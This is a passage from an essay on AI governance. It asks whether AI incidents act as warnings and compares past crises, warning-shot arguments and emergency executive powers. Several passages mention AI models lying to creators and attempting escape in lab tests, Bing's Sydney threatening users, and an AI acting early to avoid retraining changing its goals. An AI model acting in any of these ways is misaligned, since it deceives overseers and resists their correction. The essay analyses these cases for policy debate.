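| Covid-19, from 2020 | 22.1 million excess deaths | WHO Pandemic Agreement | More than 5 years | Not yet in force |

The three nuclear accidents are the most useful comparison because the same institution dealt with all of them. In March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The United States reformed reactor operator training and emergency planning, and its nuclear industry set up a body to inspect members' plants. Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own rules, but nobody proposed a treaty, because the harm had stayed inside one country, which could fix its own regulations.

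In 1982 the IAEA set up a programme of expert teams to review plants that invited them, and the first team went to South Korea in 1983. According to *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the visits lasted about three weeks and the advice was confidential and not binding. The IAEA also started a system for sharing incident reports that year. The United States, where the accident had happened, did not take part until August 1986.

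The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant measured abnormal radiation on 28 April, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only when Sweden pressed it. On 21 May the IAEA's governing board decided to have experts draft two conventions, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on helping a country that had suffered one. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and adopted both drafts by consensus, according to the IAEA's *Measures to strengthen international co-operation in nuclear safety and radiological protection* (1986). The states included the United States, the Soviet Union, both German states, and Iran and Iraq, which were at war with each other. The IAEA's members adopted the conventions on 26 September, and the one on early warning came into force a month later.

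The drafters could work this quickly because they had earlier work to build on. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the early-warning agreement was based on guidelines the IAEA had published in 1984. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal was already in the policy stream, and the accident supplied the problem and political streams.

A severe accident and a capable institution were not enough to produce a treaty after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. The accident received the same top rating on the international scale of nuclear events as Chernobyl. The IAEA had more experience than it had after Chernobyl, and the cause, an earthquake and tsunami, was obvious, but states agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Most of the harm fell on Japan, and treaties on warning and assistance already existed, so the accident did not expose a gap in international law comparable to the one Chernobyl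 had exposed. The remaining proposals would have limited how each country ran its own plants, which governments had resisted since the 1980s.

The Montreal Protocol, the most successful agreement in the table, followed a visible sign of danger more than an experience of harm. The ozone hole hardly counts as a disaster, since scientists reported it before many people had suffered from it. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Industry resisted regulation for a decade. In March 1985 governments adopted a framework convention with no limits on CFCs, and two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The protocol, which did set limits, followed in September 1987. By then the chemical company DuPont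 expected to profit from substitutes and had dropped its opposition, and senior Reagan administration officials supported a strong treaty. Countries have since phased out about 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

In 2008 the collapse of the US mortgage market led to bank failures and frozen credit in all the major economies at about the same time. Central banks and finance ministries supplied emergency loans and guarantees. The G20, a group of large economies, became the main forum for coordination, and in April 2009 it turned an existing committee into the stronger Financial Stability Board. Basel III, a set of standards for how much capital banks must hold, followed at the end of 2010. These standards have no legal force until countries write them into national law, but they have changed how banks operate. Regulators now score the world's largest banks, and any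 that score above a threshold automatically face closer supervision and extra capital requirements. As the Chatham House paper points out, most of the institutions that did this work existed before the crisis.

In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware locked victims' files and demanded payment, infecting computers in 100 countries within a day. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying an internet domain, but the attack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Private firms and the new National Cyber Security Centre organised much of the British response through informal contacts. Britain then centralised its response to cyber crises.

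The attack changed little internationally. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or prepared procedures. They credit WannaCry with helping to clarify the norms on what states may not do in cyberspace, but UN experts had developed those norms by 2015, two years before the attack, so at most it gave governments a reason to reaffirm them.

Covid-19 is the hardest case for this view because it did by far the most harm and should have given governments the strongest reason to act together. Scientists did cooperate quickly. Chinese researchers put the virus's genome in a public database in early January 2020, which helped others develop vaccines, according to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026). But governments mostly acted alone. Rich countries bought enough vaccine to cover their populations several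 times over while poorer countries waited, and the United States and China blamed each other for the pandemic.

WHO's member states did not set up a body to negotiate a pandemic agreement until December 2021, nearly two years after WHO declared an emergency. They finished the text in April 2025, after 13 formal rounds, according to IISD (2025), a research institute that follows international negotiations. The World Health Assembly, WHO's decision-making body, adopted it the next month. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reports that 124 countries voted for it in committee, none voted against and 11 abstained. The United States refused to take part.

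No country has signed the agreement, despite the headline of KBIA's article. According to PAHO (2025), WHO's regional office for the Americas, the agreement opens for signature only after the Assembly adopts a further annex, and takes effect after 60 countries have ratified it. The annex is meant to settle what countries receive in return for sharing samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens. Poorer countries want firm guarantees of vaccines and drugs, and some want everyone who uses the data to sign a contract first. Richer countries have accepted that 20 per cent of the vaccines made in a pandemic emergency would go to WHO, but they argue that conditions on the data would slow research.

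The Assembly was supposed to consider the annex in May 2026. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 with what one co-chair called "significant progress", but no final text. According to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), negotiators plan three more rounds before a new deadline in May 2027. The United States, which has left WHO, is making its own deals with individual countries, offering health aid in exchange for pathogen data. Suerie Moon, a global health researcher in Geneva, told the US radio network NPR, in a report republished by KBIA, that these deals could undermine the shared system before it exists.

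Covid-19 did lead to some binding rules. In June 2024 WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations, an older agreement that already had a procedure for changes. They had also revised the regulations in 2005, two years after the outbreak of SARS, a related disease that killed fewer than 1,000 people. The much smaller outbreak produced binding rules faster, which suggests that the death toll affects the outcome less than one might expect.

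### Five conditions and how AI compares

Five conditions help explain these outcomes: existing institutions, clear attribution, cross-border harm, political alignment and available solutions. The entries below are rough judgements, and the solutions column includes only those that governments could have put into an international agreement.

| Event | Existing institutions | Clear attribution | Cross-border harm | Political alignment | Available solutions |
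|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Few |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Financial crisis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Some |
| WannaCry | No | Only later | Yes | No | Few |
| Covid-19 | Yes, but weak | Disputed | Yes | No | Some |

The two events that met all five conditions led to new binding treaties, and the financial crisis, which nearly met them all, led to standards that many countries made binding. This fits the idea that a crisis works through what already exists. But five yes-or-no conditions have 32 possible combinations, so seven cases are too few to show which conditions matter most or whether all of them are necessary. The political alignment condition is also partly circular, because observers usually infer that governments' interests were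 aligned from the fact that they reached an agreement. In early 1986, few people would have said that the United States and the Soviet Union were well aligned on nuclear safety.

Cross-border harm is the condition most likely to hold for AI. Companies sell the same models in many countries, and attacks or failures can spread across networks, as WannaCry did. But the harm might be unequal, and a major power that escaped it might see an advantage in its rival's losses.

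Some institutions deal with AI, but none is equivalent to the IAEA of 1986, which had a technical staff, lawyers who could draft treaties, and both superpowers as members. The UN's scientific panel can establish facts, and its Global Dialogue can bring governments together. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in March 2026, before the Dialogue had met, that the UN lacked the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI.

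The talks on autonomous weapons show that a suitable forum is not enough either. States have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under a UN convention on conventional weapons. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A month earlier, 163 states had called for negotiations. Supporters of the crisis view can cite this to show how slowly governments move without a disaster. Sceptics can reply that a disaster would not remove the military reasons for keeping such weapons.

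Attribution is harder for AI than it was in most of the historical cases. Sweden could measure Chernobyl's fallout without Soviet permission. With AI, the developer holds the records and may be in another country, so the cause of a failure could stay uncertain for a long time. The dispute over the origin of Covid-19 shows that such uncertainty can become a reason not to cooperate.

AI does worst on political alignment, for the reasons Wilkinson and colleagues give for the deadlock. They would reply, fairly, that a crisis is supposed to change this condition. But of the seven events, only Chernobyl and, to some extent, the financial crisis offer much evidence of a shock bringing reluctant major powers together. In the ozone case, much of the change came from DuPont's new products, and no AI company has a comparable substitute for its most capable models that would let it profit from a ban.

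Several governments already require companies to report serious AI incidents, so a duty to warn other countries could follow the early-notification convention adopted after Chernobyl fairly closely. Limits on building dangerous systems are much further off, because states have no agreed way to check that others are complying. After a crisis, governments would therefore probably find it easier to agree on a warning system than on measures to prevent another one.

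### What the cases leave out

People choose cases like these partly because rules followed. Chernobyl is often cited because it led to conventions, while crises that produced no new rules attract less attention. The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, for instance, led to many calls for better coordination but no new treaty. Chatham House partly avoids this problem by including Covid-19 as a failure and mentioning climate change as another. But finding out how often crises lead to binding rules would require starting from a list of all serious crises, chosen without regard to what followed.

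The sample also omits treaties that governments concluded before any catastrophe in the places they cover, such as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. These treaties are evidence against the claim that only a crisis can make major powers cooperate. They may be poor comparisons for AI, though, because neither Antarctica nor outer space had a large industry when governments agreed to the limits.

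For near-existential incidents, a more serious problem is that none of the seven events damaged the institutions that then negotiated. The experts who met in Vienna in July 1986 had working governments to instruct them, and the IAEA's headquarters was in no danger. The 2008 crisis brought down banks, but not the ministries that wrote the new rules. Covid-19 came closest to disrupting governments everywhere, and it led to the slowest and least complete result. One case does not establish a trend, and quarrels over vaccines explain much of the delay. But Wilkinson and colleagues themselves suggest that narrow, technical crises may be easier to coordinate on than broad disruption.

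If they are right, the range of useful incidents is narrower than the condition A ≤ S < C implies. An incident could leave governments able to contain the threat but too busy, too poor or too suspicious of one another to negotiate. The evidence that a crisis makes joint action possible comes from events far below near-existential scale, and it gives little reason to expect a deliberate collective response to a near-existential event.

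Speed can also produce weak rules. The two Chernobyl conventions cover only what happens after an accident has begun, not how to prevent accidents or operate reactors safely. GAO found that many IAEA members, including the United States, opposed mandatory safety standards and inspections as expensive, impractical and an infringement of sovereignty. Most nuclear-armed states did not want to have to disclose minor weapons accidents, and the early-warning convention makes reporting such accidents optional. Any state can also opt out of its procedures for settling disputes. Governments did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994.

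Even the duty to warn has a weakness. A state must report an accident if radiation has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. Some governments worried that this would allow the same delay as in 1986. According to the Los Angeles Times, Boris Shcherbina, the head of the Soviet delegation, blamed that delay on a failure to understand the scale of the accident and to realise that contamination would leave the country. A government that made the same mistake under the new convention could have believed it had nothing to report. The same could happen with AI if a treaty required developers or governments to warn others only once they knew that a system had escaped their control.

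Quick agreements may also exclude those who will have to live with them. In 2008 the rich economies dominated the institutions that wrote the new financial rules, and poorer countries hurt by the crisis had little say. A similar agreement on AI would probably reflect the interests of the few states that host the main developers. But slow, inclusive talks can also leave the hardest question unanswered. Negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement got the text adopted by postponing the dispute over pathogens and vaccines, which they still have not settled.

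Wilkinson and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They say that they do not consider crises desirable, and that past crises have produced rules more reliably than they have produced good rules. They claim that a crisis could lead to rapid and binding international rules if governments, companies and international bodies are well prepared, for example with treaties already drafted. They add that those who have not prepared will have to accept what others decide.

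This reply answers the accusation that the view's supporters are hoping for a disaster, and it explains why some crises in the table led to treaties and others did not. It also makes the view much less optimistic than it first appears, because most of the work needed for joint action must now be done before the crisis. Supporters of the disabling view also want the important decisions made early. The two sides still disagree about whether it is enough to prepare a draft for governments to sign after the shock, or whether binding arrangements must be in force before it. A government can help write a draft without giving anything up, which makes a draft easier to obtain but also means it may have little effect in an emergency. The Soviet Union helped write the IAEA's 1984 guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents, but two years later it took two days to tell the agency about Chernobyl.

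## The view that warnings are ignored or misread

Some people think institutions will survive the early AI incidents, with healthy officials and working networks, but still fail to do anything useful about the danger. They expect the people running these institutions to dismiss what they see, blame the wrong cause, or respond in a way that makes the danger worse. If they are right, governments would waste any opportunity for policy change that a crisis might create.

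### Why a warning might not help

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, AI researchers who want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, made this case in August 2025 in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that a warning might come and might help, but advise against relying on one.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alarming behaviour appears gradually, and people get used to it. Around 2010, people said that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI models have since done both, but each instance was easy to dismiss because it happened only some of the time and in contrived laboratory tests, where the models may have been playing a role. *The Lemoine Effect*, another page of the supplement, names this pattern after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer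 whom people ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. The most easily alarmed person raises an alarm too early, and others correctly dismiss it. When the technology improves, the same alarm is hard to raise again because people have learned not to take it seriously.

Yudkowsky and Soares advise reacting to the warnings already visible, but the Lemoine effect is a problem for that advice. Many of those warnings are weak early signs, and treating each one as an emergency may make later alarms less credible. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly answer that a clearer sign may never come. Their evidence that the world ignores warnings is also more than a year old, and Australia has since announced an AI safety regulator after an incident that killed nobody.

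Yudkowsky and Soares also think that a disaster people survive would almost certainly come from an AI much weaker than one that could kill everyone. They think a superintelligent AI with that ability would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Governments might therefore respond to the disaster with rules for weak systems only.

This step depends on a sharp divide between AI too weak to be a serious threat and AI that nobody can stop. Critics reply that AI abilities are uneven. A system might be excellent at programming but poor at predicting how people will react, and so attempt more than it can complete. Developers also replace their models often, so a system with goals of its own might act early, before retraining changed those goals. These are good reasons to think a partial failure is possible, but they do not show that it will come before a complete failure.

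People might also conclude from a disaster that they need more advanced AI. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. Developers could say that the world now needs better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, developers could also say that a smarter model would have noticed the trick. Yudkowsky and Soares admit this may be too cynical.

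The American response to Sputnik suggests that this view is not far-fetched. The Soviet Union launched the satellite in October 1957, and many Americans realised that a rocket able to do this might also carry a nuclear warhead. Within a year, Congress had passed a law to spend heavily on education, and by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled. Americans took the warning seriously and responded by speeding up their own research.

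Even people who want to prevent a repeat need to understand what went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies with NASA, which lost three astronauts in a fire aboard Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen, and redesigned the spacecraft. AI companies cannot trace a model's bad behaviour to its source, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. The comparison is less convincing for the equipment around a model, because if an agent escapes through a badly isolated test environment, engineers can find the gap and close it.

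### Gain-of-function research after Covid-19

Yudkowsky and Soares's main precedent is gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more contagious or more harmful in order to study them. Biosecurity experts had warned for years that a dangerous virus might escape from a laboratory. Covid-19 then killed millions of people, and researchers still dispute whether it began with a laboratory accident. Yudkowsky and Soares take no side in that dispute, but argue that even a remote chance that such research had caused the pandemic should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. They also think a ban would have done little harm, because few scientists do this work and its benefits have been negligible, though many virologists would dispute that the benefits are negligible. Yet in August 2025 the research was continuing largely unrestricted around the world.

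The US government had restricted this research before the pandemic. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2021), it paused federal funding in 2014 for selected experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, after a controversy over influenza research. In 2017 it replaced the pause with a requirement that the health department weigh the risks and benefits of such work, and it was still funding such experiments in 2021. Officials therefore did not need a pandemic to take a strong measure, and they did not reimpose the pause in the first years after this one.

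A stronger measure came in July 2026, when the US government published a policy that prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes the long, technical dispute among experts that had led to a new set of rules in May 2024, meant to balance benefits and risks. Donald Trump then won a second term, with health advisers who were ready to ban the research, and issued an executive order in 2025. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, the 2026 policy could apply to any biological agent, not just those on a list, and institutions that break it can lose federal funding for up to five years. Borderline projects can still get funding after a review by an independent body. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in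 *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, points out that the ban covers recreating the 1918 influenza virus.

Yudkowsky and Soares's precedent is therefore weaker than it was when they wrote, though they had already noted that the United States seemed inclined to stop paying for this work. But the ban came six and a half years after WHO declared the Covid-19 emergency, which would be very slow for a technology changing as fast as AI. It also applies only to one government's own funding. In *Caring, the problem within*, Wain-Hobson writes that the problem took 13 years to solve, and that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia had not followed. He credits the president's order, which came after a change of leadership at the National Institutes of Health. The pandemic probably helped by turning a specialist dispute into a political one, but nobody can say whether the ban would have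 come without it.

The comparison with AI can support either pessimism or hope. Soares had already used the Covid-19 example in a 2022 post, *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. One reader replied that AI would be harder to restrict than many military technologies because it is more useful and very profitable. Another was more hopeful because people in the effective altruism movement were putting far more effort into AI policy than into preventing gain-of-function research.

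Uncertainty about the cause limits the precedent more than either of these points. Governments never had proof that a laboratory caused the pandemic, so their handling of gain-of-function research shows how they respond to a suspected cause. An AI disaster might leave them in the same position if the developer's logs were missing or disputed. If the logs made the cause clear, the precedent would be little help in predicting how governments would respond.

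### Iraq after September 11

Yudkowsky and Soares use their other precedent to show how a warning could help even if people misread it. Terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan organised the September 11 attacks in 2001, but the United States responded partly by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq. Some US officials already wanted to overthrow it, and the attacks gave them an excuse. Similarly, politicians who already feared superintelligence might use a minor disaster, caused by a much weaker AI, to win a ban on building superintelligence.

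The Iraq war is good evidence that a shock gives an advantage to people who already have a plan, but it gives no reason to expect those people to favour caution. AI developers have plans too, as do armed forces that want more AI, and they may be better organised. The United States had also attacked Afghanistan within a month of September 11, so it did not simply mistake one enemy for another.

The Iraq war is a poor model for banning superintelligence. The United States and a few allies could invade a much weaker country over the objections of France, Germany and Russia, but a ban would require rival powers to restrain their own companies and to trust, or verify, that the others were doing the same. The US government also justified the war with claims about weapons that inspectors never found, and public support fell. If politicians won a ban by blaming a catastrophe on the wrong kind of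 AI, the ban could lose support in the same way once investigators published the real cause.

### Recognising a warning

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that people have to infer that an event is a warning shot because they can't observe this directly. His example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Some people saw the threats as an early sign of AI turning against humans. Others saw a bug that Microsoft could easily patch, and many found the threats funny because Sydney couldn't carry them out.

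Gwern thinks most warnings will look like this, because an event that did serious harm would be a disaster and not a warning. The same near miss can make one person more careful and convince another that the danger is exaggerated. People still disagree this way about the Cold War, when commanders several times ordered or almost ordered nuclear attacks, but no nuclear weapon hit a city. Gwern compares the second reaction to the normalisation of deviance, in which people take risks, see no bad result and gradually start treating the risks as safe. Investigators of industrial accidents often find a long series of such episodes.

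Probability theory shows how two reasonable people can disagree about an incident. An incident should change someone's estimate of the danger according to this rule:

odds of danger afterwards = odds before × (chance of the incident if AI is dangerous ÷ chance of the incident if it is not).

Suppose two people both put the probability that AI is dangerous at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. One thinks the incident is five times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is harmless, so her odds rise to 5 to 9, or about 36%. The other thinks harmless systems would produce such incidents just as often, so he stays at 10%. Both have done the arithmetic correctly. They could have discovered their disagreement before the incident, when neither was yet defending a position on it.

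Campaigners for a pause in AI development make a similar point about the public. They think an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. In one case they imagine, an AI system running intensive-care machines kills several thousand patients, but the deaths are reported one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and relatives of a victim suspect murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest or no longer believes them.

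Opponents of superintelligence have turned these concerns into eight conditions for a successful warning. The event has to be likely and to occur early enough for people to respond. It must be vivid, sudden and unexpected, or people may not notice it or change their minds. They must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development rather than ask for more of it. Finally, someone must have a workable policy ready. The table applies some of these conditions to four possible events.

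| Possible event | Why people might notice | Why it might still fail as a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic created with the help of AI | Sudden illness and death across the world | AI's part may be impossible to prove, and governments may want more AI for medicine |
| Cyberattack on power, water or fuel supplies | Loss of services that people use every day | People already expect such attacks, and may want AI for defence |
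| Armed robots used against civilians | Frightening pictures | Robots may spread gradually, and people may blame the police or the manufacturer |
| AI in military command | A clear gain in speed on the battlefield | Much of it is secret, and armed forces may want more |

Past cyberattacks suggest that an attack gets more attention for disrupting daily life than for being technically serious. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down as a precaution, and the resulting fuel shortages and panic buying led the White House to get involved.

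The eight conditions are hard to meet partly because a warning succeeds under them only if it turns people against AI development. Someone who thought better defences were enough would call some of the same outcomes a success. Anyone who says the public has misread an event must already have a view of the correct reading, and experts do not agree on one for AI.

### Reasons to expect better

Some people who also fear superintelligence think this view compares AI with the wrong cases. With most industrial accidents, politicians could safely wait until afterwards to act, because their own lives were not at risk. They argue that nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, because governments understood their power before anyone had detonated one. They think the main obstacle with AI is that people are not paying attention or do not understand the situation, and that job losses, public statements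 by experts or incidents that kill no one could change this.

The nuclear comparison shows that a forecast alone can move a government to act on a huge scale. But governments first acted by building the weapons, partly because they feared an enemy would get them. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, but they could not agree on how to achieve it. So the comparison is a good answer to the claim that governments will ignore the danger of AI, but not to the claim that they will respond by racing to build it.

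Others accept that an ambiguous incident could lead to either sensible limits or a race, and see this as a reason to prepare, since a modest amount of work beforehand might decide the outcome. Advocates could draft policies, get to know the officials who would handle an incident, and state publicly which events would change their minds. Governments could agree in advance, before panic or commercial interests affect their judgement, what they would do after a given kind of failure.

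This kind of preparation has risks. People who expect a warning to help their cause may exaggerate weak evidence or even come to hope for a disaster. If they raise too many false alarms, the public will stop listening, as the Lemoine effect predicts. Preparation would also do little if the first serious incident left nobody able to use it.

### The dilemma of small and large incidents

If both the view that warnings fail and the view that catastrophe disables those who must respond are right, no AI disaster would help governance, because small incidents would not move anyone to act and large ones would leave nobody able to.

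This is strictly true only if the action threshold A is at or above the critical threshold C, so that no useful incident falls between them. On the two views, the thresholds move towards each other. A rises as people get used to incidents and it takes a worse one to make them act. C falls as institutions weaken or AI systems become harder to contain. But A can be rising and C falling without the two having met.

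A narrow gap could be almost as bad as none. Suppose, for illustration, that an incident ten times as severe is ten times as rare, and likewise for other multiples. Then, among incidents severe enough to move governments,

share that they can still contain = 1 − A ÷ C.

If C is ten times A, governments could contain 90% of the incidents that moved them to act. If C is twice A, they could contain half, and if C is only 10% above A, about 9%. Severe incidents may be more common than these figures assume. If an incident ten times as severe were only about three times as rare, the 90% would fall to about 68%. Nobody knows the real distribution for AI, but the calculation shows why the size of the gap between A and C matters, as well as whether there is one.

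The dilemma also assumes that how much an event alarms people depends on how much damage it does. Sputnik caused alarm without damaging anything, and governments acted on the ozone hole before it had harmed many people. With AI, a foiled attack or a convincing demonstration might likewise frighten officials while leaving every institution intact. Such an event would lower threshold A without affecting threshold C. Supporters of the dilemma have to explain why AI would produce no events of this kind, or why people would dismiss all of them.

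Even if the gap is wide, the response can fail because governments misread the warning. They might act after a moderate incident, with all their institutions working, but choose a policy that speeds up the dangerous development.

A single incident could show that a gap exists if governments contained it and it led several of them to take joint action that required sacrifices. Chernobyl roughly met this test for nuclear accidents, although the treaties that followed were modest. For AI, the action would have to go beyond new reporting forms, for example by delaying a profitable system or letting foreign inspectors examine it. It would also have to address the cause of the incident and last after public attention faded. A series of increasingly severe incidents that drew weaker and weaker reactions would be evidence against a gap.

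Exercises could help estimate the other threshold, C. If responders contained a realistic simulated incident more severe than one that had already moved governments to act, that would suggest C was some way above A. The result would apply only to systems like the one in the exercise. A more capable AI could be harder to contain, so governments would have to repeat the exercise as the technology improved.

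## The view that emergencies should be left to the executive

A government can act on an incident without waiting for a treaty, or even for its own parliament. Some legal scholars think the executive (a president or prime minister and their ministries) has always acted first in emergencies and should continue to, with everyone else judging the results later. On this view, it matters less whether an AI catastrophe would disable a deliberate collective response, because a country would not need one until the danger had passed.

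Most countries have laws granting emergency powers, which let a government act without the usual procedures or limits and are meant to be temporary. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, find explicit emergency provisions in nine out of ten constitutions.

### Why legislatures and courts come too late

Rossiter (1948) makes the classic argument in *Constitutional dictatorship*, a study of how the United States, Britain, France and interwar Germany governed during crises. Ogden (1949), in *Book Reviews and Notices*, quotes his premise that the complex machinery of a democratic state suits peaceful conditions and often cannot cope with a great national crisis. Rossiter concluded that every democracy needs a lawful way to give someone nearly dictatorial power temporarily. Levinson and Balkin, in *Constitutional Dictatorship*, define this power as a right to make binding decisions "unhindered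 by timely legal checks". Courts and parliaments may still review the decisions, but only after they take effect.

The Roman Republic had an emergency office, the dictatorship, for about three hundred years. When the Senate called for a dictator, a consul appointed him but could not choose himself, which gave the consuls a reason to resist appointing one. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, notes that about ninety dictators served under a six-month limit and none broke it. But according to the encyclopedia article *Crisis Government*, generals turned the office into a permanent regime during the civil wars of the first century BC.

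In a passage reprinted in a blog post, *IS AMERICA AT RISK OF "CONSTITUTIONAL DICTATORSHIP"?* (2018), Rossiter warns that a temporary dictatorship may become permanent, and that even a successful one leaves the state more powerful than before. He wanted someone other than the person using emergency powers to decide when they began and ended. Germany shows what can happen without that safeguard. Article 48 of its 1919 constitution let the president issue emergency decrees. In February 1933 Hitler's government had the president use it to suspend civil liberties, and never restored them.

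The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule make a more recent case in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), which compares the American responses to the September 11 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis. They borrow the idea that legislatures and courts "come too late" from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party. They argue that before a crisis, legislators have little reason to spend time on a law that no group of voters is demanding. Once a crisis begins, legislatures have too many members and procedures to keep up with events.

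Officials therefore begin with whatever old laws they can find. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt regulated the banks under a 1917 law on trading with the enemy, and in 2008 officials stretched a 1932 law to rescue the insurer AIG. The executive then asks for new powers, and the legislature grants most of them. Congress authorised military force a week after September 11, and within seven weeks of the attacks it had passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers. It did grant a narrower authorisation of force than the executive had requested, and it put an expiry date on parts of the Patriot Act. The Supreme Court did not rule on the president's power to detain suspected terrorists until 2004. It ruled against the government in 2006 and 2008, but as Posner and Vermeule point out, neither decision ordered anyone's release.

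In the financial crisis, Congress arguably did more than Posner and Vermeule's account suggests. The Treasury asked for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets, with no review by the courts. The House of Representatives rejected a version of the plan on 29 September 2008, and the stock market fell sharply. Congress passed the law a few days later, after adding oversight and a power the administration had not requested, to buy shares in troubled firms. Within weeks the Treasury was using that power to put capital directly into banks. But the debate took about two weeks, and the delay made the panic worse. An AI incident that spread within hours would not allow two weeks of debate.

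Posner and Vermeule also rely on the executive knowing more than the legislature. This is reasonable for terrorism, because the executive runs the intelligence agencies. But when an AI developer holds the records of an incident, a president might know little more than a legislator who has read the news. An executive acting alone decides faster, but this does not help anyone detect an incident or find its cause, and a small group of leaders may still choose badly.

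### Whether politics restrains the executive

In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), Posner and Vermeule argue that a strong presidency is inevitable in the modern world. They expect little from legal limits, but think elections and public opinion prevent the worst abuses. A review in Law & Liberty quotes their claim that the executive "is in some ways more constrained than ever before".

Their evidence is the difference between the two crises. In 2001 George W. Bush was popular, and his administration claimed constitutional authority to override laws passed by Congress. By 2008 it had lost much of its credibility through the Iraq war and its handling of Hurricane Katrina, and it asked Congress for permission. *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, a critical review of the book, recounts that Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson went down on one knee before the Speaker of the House to plead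 for legislation, after officials had explained that the central bank had reached the limits of its legal authority. The reviewer takes this as a sign that the law still matters. The episode cannot settle the argument, because Paulson faced both legal limits and the political weakness of an unpopular president.

Donald Trump's declaration of an emergency at the Mexican border in February 2019 is a better test, because the public opposed it from the start. Weitzman (2021) cites a poll taken that month in which 37% approved and 55% disapproved. Congress voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution, and it lasted almost two years, until he left office. Voters had by then removed him, for many reasons besides this one. Voters may therefore punish a leader eventually without stopping the measure they dislike.

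Gene Healy, a critic of presidential power, accepts much of Posner and Vermeule's description but not their view that such a presidency is good. A review in The Austrian, a libertarian magazine, objects that voters may be able to detect a leader who only pretends to care about the public, but this does not protect them from one who sincerely cares and is badly mistaken. That is a serious worry in an AI emergency, where an honest leader who misidentified the cause might order the wrong systems shut down.

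Political restraint would also be weaker after a near-existential incident than after September 11. A government might have to postpone elections, and voters without working communications would struggle to learn what it had done. If an order to cut off electricity to half a continent turned out to be a mistake, an election two years later could not undo the resulting deaths. Foreigners harmed by the order could not vote in that election. The people making the decision could also be managers of an AI company, whom no one elected.

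### Scarry on thinking before the emergency

The Harvard scholar Elaine Scarry rejects the choice between acting quickly and deliberating. In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), she argues that the claim of emergency is a way to get people to stop thinking. Governments say there is no time for the usual procedures, and people give up decisions that belong to them. Scarry called this claim "spurious" in an interview with David Johnson of the *Boston Review*. She argues that people can do most of their deliberation in advance and put the results into laws and drills, so that they can act fast in an emergency. For example, a surgeon in a crisis may have to invent one step but has already rehearsed the other nine.

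Honig (2014), in *Three Models of Emergency Politics*, describes Scarry's examples, which range from a single patient to a nuclear war. Where many people have learned to restart a stopped heart, bystanders step in without looking for an expert, and fewer patients die. Farming communities in Saskatchewan sign contracts that specify who will bring which tools to a flood or fire, because otherwise everyone might bring a shovel and no one a rope. Switzerland went further and obliged its citizens to provide for fallout shelters. The country has shelter space for 114% of its population, according to Rain Taxi's review of Scarry's later book, *Thermonuclear Monarchy*.

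The United States built its major shelters for its leaders. Scarry observes that even this plan depends on the public, because a president fleeing Washington by road would need drivers to pull over. Nobody has asked drivers to agree to this or had them practice it.

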